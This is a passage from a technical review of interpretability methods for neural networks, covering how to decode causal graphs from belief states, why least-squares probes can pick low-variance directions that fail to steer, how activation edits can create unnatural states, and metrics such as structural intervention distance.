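| 1 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 32 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 49 | 39 | 34 | 34 | 40 | 37 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 35 |
| 5 | 95 | 52 | 44 | 42 | 60 | 58 | 58 | 42 | 44 | 38 |
| 7 | 100 | 70 | 56 | 50 | 76 | 77 | 69 | 59 | 60 | 45 |
| 9 | 98 | 69 | 49 | 45 | 76 | 72 | 67 | 65 | 66 | 62 |
| 12 | 96 | 62 | 43 | 46 | 72 | 67 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 64 |

In the ninth layer, the decoders get each of the six arrow weights right 68% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, they would recover all six in about 10% of systems. The network's answers are almost exact, so by the time it answers, it must have much more precise information than these decoders find. The vector may represent the arrows nonlinearly, or the network may retrieve some of them only when it reads the query.

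The accuracies for the four constants suggest that the decoders may be reading something other than the weights. Without interventions, the average of V₁ is w₁₁, but the average of V₂ is w₂₂ + w₁₁w₁₂, and the later averages depend on still more weights. If the vector held only these averages, and each decoder guessed a variable's constant from its average, the best possible accuracies would be 100%, 70%, 58% and 52%. The decoders' accuracies at the seventh layer are 100%, 70%, 56% and 50%. This close match is what we would expect if the vector held averages, but it doesn't prove that it does.

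### Flipping one causal weight

For the edit, Butkus and Kriegeskorte gave the network a query about system ARTQ, with V₁ observed at −0.8, V₄ observed at −0.3 and V₃ set to 0.9. This system has no arrow from V₁ to V₂. They then used gradient descent to change the layer 3 activations until the decoder's output for w₁₂ went from 0 to 1, which adds the arrow to the decoded graph.

In the altered system, V₁ has to stay at −0.8 because nothing in the query changes it, and V₃ has to stay at 0.9 because the intervention fixes it. V₂ should fall because it now depends on V₁, which is negative. After the edit, the network's predictions matched the calculated answers.

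This is good evidence that the edited activations affect the network's causal answers, but it is only one query. The success is also a little surprising because, according to the table, the layer 3 decoder for w₁₂ was right only 40% of the time, so it was a poor guide for editing that weight. To know how reliable the edit is, we need to know how often it succeeds across many systems and weights, and how often random edits of the same size succeed. In a thread about the NeurIPS version, Butkus (2025) writes that this version also uses nonlinear probes and points to more quantitative results on the edits.

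A single query also can't distinguish a new arrow from a lower constant. With V₁ at −0.8, an arrow of strength 1 lowers V₂ by 0.8, apart from any adjustment for the observed V₄. Lowering the constant w₂₂ by 0.8 would do the same. This matters because the decoders may be reading averages. A second query that sets V₁ to 2 would tell them apart, because the arrow should raise V₂ by 2, while the lower constant would still lower it by 0.8.

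### When the best decoder has no effect

A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may use the information but represent it along a different direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports a clear case in the transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained on a process with three hidden states. The original study recovered the fractal of exact beliefs by linear regression but did not test whether editing those beliefs changed the network's predictions.

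Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of finding the relevant directions:

- **Ordinary least squares** picks the weights that predict the beliefs with the smallest squared error.
- **Ridge regression** does the same but adds a penalty, λ, on large weights. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes with many values of λ and kept the one that steered best.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** ignores decoding and looks for directions whose edits produce the right outputs.

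The three-state process suits this test because one can calculate the correct next-token probabilities for any belief. Emneby and colleagues used every sequence of up to eight tokens, each weighted by its probability. They moved the decoded belief from three starting points towards 496 targets and compared the network's probabilities with the correct ones.

They ran a second test on the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999 and a probe that predicted a person's birth year. They replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with the value for another person, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's.

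| Network | Method | Decoding error | Steering error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state process | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Three-state process | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Three-state process | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
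| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Both error columns show mean squared errors. On the three-state process, the ridge probe's decoding error was about 42 times that of least squares, and its picture of the fractal was visibly distorted. But its steering error was about 110 times smaller than that of least squares. The least-squares edits had almost no effect on the network's output. On Llama, their steering error was the same as with no edit, while ridge and DAS roughly halved it.

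The ridge results show that the network uses the beliefs it represents. They also strengthen the original finding about belief geometry, because the predictions mostly changed to match the new beliefs. If researchers had tried only the least-squares probe, they could have concluded that the network represents beliefs without using them.

### Why least squares picks quiet directions

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Take the principal directions of the activations, which are uncorrelated with each other, so that regression can solve for each weight separately. Let zⱼ be the activation's coordinate along one such direction in example j, and fⱼ the target, both measured from their averages. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimizes

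Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Least squares is the case with λ = 0. It divides by the variance alone, so a direction that barely varies can get a huge weight even if it has only a tiny covariance with the target.

An invented example shows how this affects an edit. Suppose the target has a variance of 1, of which a loud direction explains 81% and a quiet one explains 1%, and the network uses only the loud direction.

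| | Loud direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Covariance with target | 1.8 | 0.0001 |
| Least-squares weight | 0.45 | 100 |
| Least-squares edit | 0.000045 | 0.01 |
| Ridge weight, with λ/n = 0.01 | 0.449 | 0.01 |
| Ridge edit | 2.2 | 0.05 |

Each edit is the smallest change in activations that raises the decoder's output by 1. The least-squares edit is almost entirely along the quiet direction, because a small step there changes the decoder's output a lot. It hardly changes the activations along the loud direction or the network's prediction. The ridge decoder doesn't explain the extra 1% of variance, but its edit moves the activations by 2.2 along the loud direction, about one standard deviation.

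Random noise alone can produce the necessary covariance. In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the target has a typical covariance with it of σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the direction and the target. Its least-squares weight is about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ shrinks. In Llama, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions.

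For the three-state process, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the data include every sequence. Emneby and colleagues leave open where this direction's covariance with the belief comes from, but the formula inflates the weight whatever the source.

Testing the decoder on new examples doesn't reliably reveal the problem. It did on Llama, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on held-out prompts, while the ridge error only rose from 0.27 to 0.28. But on held-out sequences from the three-state process, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error, and edits made with it still had no effect.

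The mathematics shows why least squares can fail, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression finds the directions the network uses. Steering also got worse again when the penalty was too large. Choosing λ also requires edits whose correct outcomes are known. A study of causal graphs can calculate these outcomes from the altered SCM, but it should choose λ on one set of systems and report the steering error on another.

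The theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas graph decoders usually output the probability of an arrow, but a similar problem seems likely for them. Gradient descent changes the activations most in the directions to which the decoder is most sensitive, and those directions need not affect the rest of the network.

### Writing a belief instead of reading it

*Beliefs in feedback* reports the same difficulty in editing a transformer's beliefs about two processes that influence each other. The probes were accurate, but some seemed to follow low-variance directions that mirrored the belief and had little effect on the output.

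They solved this by reversing the regression, as Kutluozen and colleagues did to measure reverse predictivity, and predicted the activations h from both beliefs at once:

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the exact beliefs about the two processes, c is a constant vector, and the matrices E₁ and E₂ describe how the activations change with each belief. The researchers call this a joint encoder, but it is only a linear map fitted afterwards, not the network that produced the activations. To replace the belief about the first process with b₁′, they added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the activations.

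This regression divides by the variance of the belief, not by the variance of each direction in the activations. In the invented example, it would move the activations by 1.8 along the loud direction and by 0.0001 along the quiet one for each unit of the target. For a single target, ridge regression approaches the same direction as λ becomes very large, since its weights are then proportional to the covariances. In *Beliefs in feedback*, the directions for reading and writing a belief had an average overlap of 0.05, so they were nearly at right angles.

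For each edit, the researchers took the new belief about one process from another sequence and left the belief about the other process unchanged. They then calculated the prediction that an ideal observer with this pair of beliefs would make. The edits moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way from the original to the ideal one. This figure excludes roughly a quarter of the edits, for which the old and new predictions were too similar to tell apart.

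Partial edits also worked. When the researchers moved the belief halfway, the output was 16 to 56 times closer to the ideal prediction for the halfway belief than to the prediction for either endpoint. We would expect this if the output depends smoothly on the belief, but not if the edit triggers one of a few stored responses.

The method failed in both systems that included a particular two-state process. In three of the four cases there, the edit moved the prediction between 69% and 90% of the way to the target. In the fourth, it left the prediction 41% further from the target than no edit. Removing the part of that edit that overlapped with the other belief's directions changed the result from −41% to +14%, which suggests that editing one belief had damaged the other. The researchers don't know why this process is different.

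These edits came after the transformer's last layer, where only a normalization step and the output map remain. Emneby and colleagues also ran their three-state test at the end of the network. Both tests show that the output map uses the belief, but not that earlier layers compute with it. Much more computation follows the edits to Llama's eighth layer and to layer 3 of the SCM network, so success there is better evidence of how the network uses the information.

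The same approach could work for graphs. Researchers could fit a regression that predicts the belief state from the adjacency matrix, as for reverse predictivity, and then add the regression's vector for the arrow they want to change to the belief state. They would have to avoid changes that create a cycle, because the network has never had to represent a system with one.

### Edits that create unnatural states

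An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason, by pushing the network into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same thing happens with almost any other shape.

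Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods, including DAS, shift activations away from their natural values. But a shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. In the invented example, the ridge edit moves the activation by 0.05 along the quiet direction, which is 50 times the standard deviation in that direction. This has no effect if the network never reads that direction. A shift is misleading when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive.

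*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. With convenient weights, the example works like this. The first unit equals the input x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 but would have an effect if it were active. The third equals x and determines the output:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Suppose we edit the activations along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, copying its value from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1. This adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The edited direction seems to carry x, but the network uses neither unit on natural inputs. The edit works because it takes information about x from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

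One check removes the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, here h₁, and repeats the edit. The remaining part, h₂, is 0 for every input, so copying it changes nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. A second check compares the edit with a swap of the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment on a language model from the earlier study, in which an edit along one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Swapping the layer's entire output scored −8% on the same measure. Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

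Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect such cases. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts, then switched them off to see which successful edits depended on them. Measuring how far an edit had moved the activations from their nearest natural neighbours didn't help identify these misleading edits. On a task about gendered pronouns, the ROC AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

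Liu and Chen got better results from a test on later units. They reran each edit while holding those units within the range they have on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test identified the misleading edits with a ROC AUC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway drove units outside their range. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

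How researchers choose an edit affects the risk that it works through a hidden pathway. DAS searches for any edit that produces the right output, and in models where the planted pathways drove units outside their range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Butkus and Kriegeskorte used gradient descent only to change the decoder's output and did not reward correct predictions. If their edits had worked through a hidden pathway, it would have had to produce the right answers for all four variables by accident. Emneby and colleagues also fitted each ridge probe to decode, and used the steering results only to choose among a few penalties.

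Misleading edits may be rare in ordinary networks. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successful edits on a grammar task depended on such units after Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. These figures exclude pathways whose units all stay within their natural range.

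Researchers could check the SCM study's edit against activations that the network produces without any editing. The study's 59,049 systems include every combination of weights, so one of them differs from ARTQ only in having the arrow from V₁ to V₂. Researchers could give the network that system's code and copy the activations at the four code letters into the query about ARTQ. If the decoder-guided edit changes the answers in the same way as the copied activations do, over many systems and queries, an unnatural state becomes a much less likely explanation for the edit's effect.

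## Does a correct graph amount to a correct causal model?

An arrow in a causal graph shows only that one variable directly affects another. The mechanism determines whether the effect is positive or negative, how large it is and how it combines with other effects, but the adjacency matrix doesn't include the mechanism. A network can therefore hold a correct graph and still make wrong predictions.

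Two variables are enough to show this. In the formula that Ke and colleagues used to generate their data in 2020, a variable X₂ whose only cause is X₁ takes the value +1 with probability sigmoid(5 · U · x₁). The sign U differs from system to system:

| | U = +1 | U = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for X₁→X₂ in the adjacency matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that X₂ = +1 after setting X₁ to +1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
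| Probability that X₂ = +1 after setting X₁ to −1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Suppose an encoder stores only the absolute difference between the two probabilities, which is 98.7 percentage points in both systems. A decoder that outputs an arrow whenever this number is large gets every graph right, but the stored vector doesn't include the sign of the effect. If both signs are equally common, the best prediction of X₂ from this vector is always 50%, with a log loss of 1 bit. A network that also stored the sign would average 0.06 bits. A network that always predicted a positive effect would average about 7 bits in the systems with U = −1.

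A graph leaves more of the causal model unspecified as the number of variables grows. If five variables have all ten possible arrows, the 2020 formula allows 16,384 combinations of signs and gates. Identifying one of these combinations takes 14 bits if they are equally likely, while identifying the graph takes only 10 bits if each arrow is as likely to be present as absent.

Researchers can test for some of what a graph omits by including it in the decoder's labels. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained decoders to distinguish weights of −1, 0 and 1, which tested the sign of each effect as well as its presence. This works when a few numbers describe every mechanism. If the mechanisms are arbitrary functions, it is simpler to test the model's predictions.

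### Predictions under every intervention

Ke and colleagues rejected a comparison of predictions under every intervention as "prohibitively expensive even for medium-sized graphs". With n binary variables, there are 3ⁿ combinations to check:

- Of the 243 combinations for five variables, one sets nothing and 32 set everything, which leaves 210 with something to predict after an intervention.
- At a million predictions per second, the 3.5 billion combinations for twenty variables would take about an hour for each causal system.
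- Thirty variables allow about 206 trillion, which would take six and a half years.

The resources required were therefore no obstacle for the five-variable systems in the 2020 study. A bigger problem was that the network, as described, had no component that predicted the outcome of an intervention from the belief state.

For larger systems, testing a random sample of interventions avoids most of the work. If the error on each intervention lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality 738 random interventions are enough to estimate the average error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of variables. Estimating it to within 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 18,400.

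A small average error can still hide serious mistakes. If a model fails on one intervention in a thousand, a sample of 738 has a 48% chance of missing every failure. Uniform sampling also mostly picks interventions that set many variables. With twenty variables, an intervention sets 13 on average, and only 40 of the 3.5 billion possible interventions set exactly one. A better plan is to test all 40 of those and all 760 that set two variables, then sample from the rest.

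Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, propose a test that needs even fewer interventions, only 20 for 20 variables. They set each variable to one fixed value and compare the predicted and true distributions of every other variable. They doubt that testing more values would add much, but it would in the 2020 systems, where a variable without causes nearly always takes the same value. Setting it to that value reveals almost nothing about its effects.

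Predictions can also be tested when nobody knows the true graph. *PACER* (2026), a method for inferring causal graphs from large experiments, does this on a gene regulation dataset by scoring models on how well they predict the results of interventions that were not in their training data.

### Counting the effects that a wrong graph gets wrong

Structural intervention distance (SID) is a compromise between scoring arrows and scoring predictions. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, imagine an analyst who has unlimited passive data from the true system but relies on the decoded graph to interpret it. To find the effect of X on Y, the analyst compares records in which X's direct causes, according to that graph, have the same values:

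p(y | X set to x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z)

Here z runs over the possible values of those direct causes. If Y is a direct cause of X in the graph, the analyst concludes that X has no effect on Y. SID is the number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which this procedure can give the wrong answer. It ranges from 0 to p(p − 1) for p variables.

Take the exercise example, with arrows A→E, A→H and E→H, and add a fourth variable, D, the distance to the nearest gym, with an arrow D→E. Consider two decoded graphs that each miss one arrow:

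- **Without D→E**, the analyst still compares people of the same age and gets the effect of exercise on health right. The only mistake is to conclude that exercise changes the distance to the gym. SID is 1.
- **Without A→E**, the analyst compares people of different ages. With the equations used earlier, setting exercise to 3 appears to raise average health to 6, when the true average is 3. The analyst also concludes that exercise changes people's age. SID is 2.

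The gap grows if age and exercise affect more variables. With ten measures of health instead of one, missing D→E still causes one mistake and missing A→E causes eleven, but both errors lower edge accuracy by the same amount.

A reversed arrow can cause even more errors. In a five-variable example from Peters and Bühlmann, it makes eight of the 20 effects wrong. They prove that a single wrong arrow can cause at most 2(p − 1) errors in a graph with p variables, so eight is the maximum for five variables.

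The choice of metric can also change which method looks best. In simulations with 40 variables and 100 records, Peters and Bühlmann found that, of the methods they compared, the PC algorithm had the best structural Hamming distance but the worst SID. Its output does not settle the direction of some edges, so its average SID was 91 with the most favourable choice of directions and 124 with the least favourable, compared with 119 for random graphs.

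On the other hand, SID is zero whenever the decoded graph contains all the true arrows, even if it has extra ones, because unlimited data would show that the extra causes make no difference. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, prove the same for a family of similar distances. So if the variables have a fixed causal order, a decoder can get a perfect SID without using the belief state, by reporting every arrow the order allows. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of arrows.

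SID also depends on how the imagined analyst uses the graph. Henckel and colleagues define a version in which the analyst holds all of X's ancestors constant, not just its direct causes. This version mainly tests whether the graph has the variables in the right causal order. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* reports it alongside structural Hamming distance.

None of these counts reflects the size of an effect. Garant and Jensen give an example in which V₃ equals V₁ + 0.1V₂ plus noise. Leaving out either arrow adds one to both structural Hamming distance and SID. They set each cause to 2 and measured the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of V₃, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance was 0.68 without the arrow from V₁ and 0.08 without the arrow from V₂.

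More importantly for belief states, SID assumes the analyst learns the mechanisms from perfect data, whereas a network can only use the mechanisms it has learned. So in the two-variable example, the decoded graph has an SID of zero even if the network gets the sign of every effect wrong.

### What behaviour can reveal

Testing behaviour avoids this gap because good choices depend on the sign and size of effects. In the 2019 tests by Dasgupta and colleagues, every arrow had a strength of +1 or −1 and one variable was hidden. After four steps of gathering information, the agent had to pick the variable that would be highest when the program set one variable to −5.

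In the first experiment, the agent could only observe. It chose a variable and saw a record in which that variable happened to equal 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared it with a baseline that knew every correlation exactly but could not reason about causes. The agent earned more than the baseline only when the variable set by the program had a direct cause. Those are the cases where setting a variable and observing it have different implications, so this is good evidence that the agent did more than track correlations.

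In the second experiment, the agent could set variables to 5 itself. It did better than the observing agent when a hidden common cause made passive records misleading. But this result is weaker evidence about inner structure, because effects in the main experiments were linear, so setting a variable to −5 has, on average, exactly the opposite effect of setting it to 5. An agent could remember its four results and pick the variable that had fallen furthest, without working out which effects were direct.

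In a third experiment, agents had to work out what would have happened in the previous step under a different intervention, with the same random noise. Agents that could use the noise did better when several variables tied for the highest average value, so they must have learned something about individual outcomes as well as average effects. Ke and colleagues concluded that the 2019 results "suggest (but do not prove)" causal reasoning.

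Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested simpler explanations more directly. They trained an agent to imitate an expert that first intervened on each of five variables, then chose the best action to raise a given one. In training, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, but in the test D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, so it must have learned about D's influence on E from its own experiments.

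Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four simple rules. Two used correlations, one repeated whichever action had produced the highest value, and one repeated the action that had changed the target most, reversing it if the change was negative. The agent's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of the rules. However, the rules often lead to the same action as the expert's, and the agent could have used a rule that wasn't tested. The researchers did not examine the agent's internal state, so the results don't show whether it represented a graph, a table of responses or something else.

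With enough tests, behaviour can in principle determine the whole causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has to make a decision after being told how the environment has changed. They prove that for almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal decisions under a large enough set of interventions determine both the graph and the probabilities in its mechanisms. The proof works by mixing interventions in varying proportions and deriving the probabilities from the proportions at which the best decision changes.

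The theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's reward, and it assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment. It also requires far more tests than either experiment included. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are approximate and weak arrows may be missing. Even when its conditions are met, the theorem shows only that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the model. The model itself could be spread across the network in a form that no practical decoder can read.

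The kind of task matters too. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue sequences of goals. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n is the longest sequence the agent can handle and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

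√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent with sequences of 51 goals and a true probability of 50%, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. But if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, we can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from its choices, because it only has to pick the best action, and many different sets of probabilities can make the same action best.

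### Good one-step predictions with the wrong arrows

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, measured graphs, predictions and decisions in the same models. These were networks trained to predict how a system of 10 or 20 variables would respond to an action. Effects in each system took one time step. A planner used each network to simulate candidate actions three steps ahead and rejected those predicted to be unsafe.

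The main network contains an explicit graph, which it learns without graph labels, so this study needed no decoder. One version places the graph on the observed variables, and the other places it on latent variables that an encoder computes from the observations. Madapathi compared both versions with three networks that have no graph.

In the table, excess violations measure how often the planner chose unsafe actions. A score of 0 matches an oracle that simulates the true system, and a score of 1 matches a planner that assumes actions have no effect. Errors are mean squared errors.

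| Variables | Network | Wrong arrows | One-step error | Three-step error | Excess violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Graph on observed variables | 0 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| 10 | Graph on latent variables | 7.9 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.68 |
| 10 | Latent variables, every arrow kept | 76.8 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.35 |
| 10 | True graph supplied | 0 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| 20 | Graph on observed variables | 3.3 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.41 |
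| 20 | Graph on latent variables | 62.3 | 0.061 | 0.157 | 0.90 |
| 20 | True graph supplied | 0 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.34 |

On the smaller systems, the latent network's one-step error was close to those of the three networks without a graph, but it planned worst. Its excess violations were 0.68 on the smaller systems and 0.90 on the larger ones, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 and 0.72 to 0.81 for the others. One-step error was a poor guide to planning performance because noise dominates it. Even a perfect network would have an error above 0.02, and every network's error on the smaller systems was between 0.030 and 0.046.

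The wrong arrows explain only part of the bad planning. The latent network applies an action on the third observed variable to its third latent variable, and nothing in training ensures that the two correspond. Some arrows may therefore count as wrong only because the latent variables are arranged differently. When Madapathi had the planner set the observed variable directly, with the same network and arrows, excess violations on the smaller systems fell from 0.68 to 0.34.

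The version with every possible arrow is further evidence that counting wrong arrows can mislead, because it had about 77 wrong arrows and planned much better than the version with eight. When Madapathi added training data on what would have happened under different actions, the excess violations of the version with every arrow fell to 0.20, below the 0.25 of the network with the correct graph and the same extra data. This fits SID's treatment of extra arrows. *Causal Local States* (Braun, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about forecasting. Unnecessary inputs require more computation and make a model harder to interpret, but they don't make it invalid.

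A network can recover the correct graph and still have an inaccurate causal model. On all five of the smaller systems, the network with observed variables recovered every arrow and added none, but planning with it still left about a quarter of the gap between the planner that ignored its actions and the oracle. Supplying the true graph made almost no difference. Since the oracle starts from the same noisy observations, the remaining gap comes from errors in the learned mechanisms.

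A correct structure did help with new combinations of actions. Every network had trained on actions that set one variable at a time. When an action set two at once in the smaller systems, the network with observed variables scored 0.18 (lower is better), while the best network without a graph scored 0.28, even when the planner set the variables directly. But Madapathi tested only seven systems, all of the kind the network's design assumes.

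Safe behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct graph. An earlier version of the study reported 36 times fewer safety violations than a transformer and treated a structural Hamming distance of 8 as a sign that the network had learned the graph precisely. But the true graph had eight arrows, so an empty graph gets the same score, and when Madapathi reran the experiment, the network had learned no arrows at all. It could still choose safe actions because every action in that test directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. The new version withdraws both claims and tests variables that actions affect only through the graph.

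## What does a failed decoding show, and where can the test not be used?

A graph decoder can score no better than its floor for reasons unrelated to the network under test. Inferring from low probe performance that a property is absent from a representation, as Belinkov notes researchers often do, is weaker than inferring from high performance that it is present. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, their representations must differ, but if it gives the same output, they may or may not differ, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally. A probe can prove absence only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads.

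Earlier experiments already include several ways to fail:

- **The decoder may be too weak or badly trained.** The LSTM baseline of 2020 learned from the true graphs and still fell far short of what the records allowed.
- **The decoder may read the wrong place.** Butkus and Kriegeskorte's decoders found almost nothing in the first two layers and much more in later ones. Gregor and colleagues' map decoder received only a few look-ups from the memory that stored all past vectors.
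- **The data may not determine the graph.** With passive records from Markov equivalent systems, even a perfect belief state leaves some directions open.

A network can seem to get worse when the data become less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends on its sampling error, which the network receives, and on how much the true effects vary between studies, which it has to infer. Garg probed for the log of the total weight. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on test data dominated by sampling error. But the highest possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the R² available from the sampling errors alone rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore achieved 78% of the possible gain over the sampling errors alone on the original test data, and 82% on the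 less informative data.

A test can also be too small to detect a signal that is there. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes for demographic information in text, where only some sentences contain a clue. If a share α of the inputs carry a clue, and the two groups of clue-bearing inputs are s standard deviations apart, the best achievable ROC AUC is

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

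where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Something similar can happen with arrows. In the three-variable chain from the 2020 systems, only about one episode in eight contained a record that could reveal an extra arrow from X₁ to X₃. With α = 1/8 and s = 2, the formula gives 0.56. On 100 test episodes, chance alone moves the ROC AUC by about 0.06, so the best possible decoder would usually look like one that had found nothing. Several hundred episodes would be enough to tell them apart. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered".

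*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, we still gain strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on whether those probes would have detected the information if it had been there, which researchers can test.

### Planting a graph on purpose

A positive control puts a known signal into the representation and checks that the method finds it. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing genetic sequences, treats an empty result as informative only if the same procedure recovers a planted effect of comparable size. For a graph decoder, researchers could add a code for the true graph to each belief state h:

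h′ = h + c Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the entry of the adjacency matrix, vᵢⱼ is a fixed random direction for that entry, and c sets the strength of the code. They would then train a new decoder on h′ with the same settings and number of graphs, and repeat this for several values of c. Suppose the decoder fails on h and finds the planted graph only when the code accounts for a fifth of the variance. The original failure is then evidence against a code of that kind and strength, but h could still contain a weaker one.

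*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that certain descriptors of a network's checkpoints did not reliably beat a placebo. To calibrate this negative result, the researchers injected a known signal at increasing strengths and reran the whole analysis. Detection became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real descriptors, and they draw no conclusion about weaker signals.

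The kind of code matters too, since a sum of fixed directions is about the easiest to decode. A harder code draws a random bit K for each arrow, then stores K along one direction and whether K differs from Mᵢⱼ along another. No weighted sum of the two stored values can recover the arrow, but a small nonlinear network can. If a decoder finds the easier code but misses the harder one, its failure on the real belief state is evidence only against simple codes.

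Researchers should plant the test signal in the network they are studying rather than in a simulation, which may lack the network's noise. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this before relying on an estimator that returned 2 everywhere in a language model. The estimator returned 2.00 and 4.00 for planted signals with true values of 2 and 4, so it could have detected a value other than 2 in the model. *Tracr* (2023) offers another option by compiling a readable program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know exactly what the network computes. Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones, though, so a decoder that works on them may still fail on a trained network.

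In the 2020 study, the version without a stop-gradient is a rough positive control. Its 95% accuracy shows that the decoder can read a graph from a vector of that size. But the encoder and decoder were trained together, so the encoder could learn a code that was easy to decode. Training an encoder only on prediction doesn't push it to do that.

### Vectors that steer a model but can't be read

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared reading and steering in language models. Nadaf steered the models by adding function vectors to their activations. A function vector is the average of a model's activations over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, minus the average over prompts without examples. With the vector added, the model often performs the task without any examples.

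Nadaf tried 12 tasks on six models, which makes 72 cases. The main readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output map to an earlier layer. It succeeded if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time, and steering succeeded if its accuracy was above 10%. Nadaf had expected to find answers that could be read but not steered, and mostly found the opposite:

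| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf then trained a two-layer network to read the answers, with random labels as a control. It recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked. The clearest recovery was for the first letter of a word in one version of Gemma, where the logit lens succeeded 8% of the time and the trained network 91%, compared with 35% on random labels. In a separate check, a rescaled version of the lens recovered only one of 14 cases that could be steered but not read.

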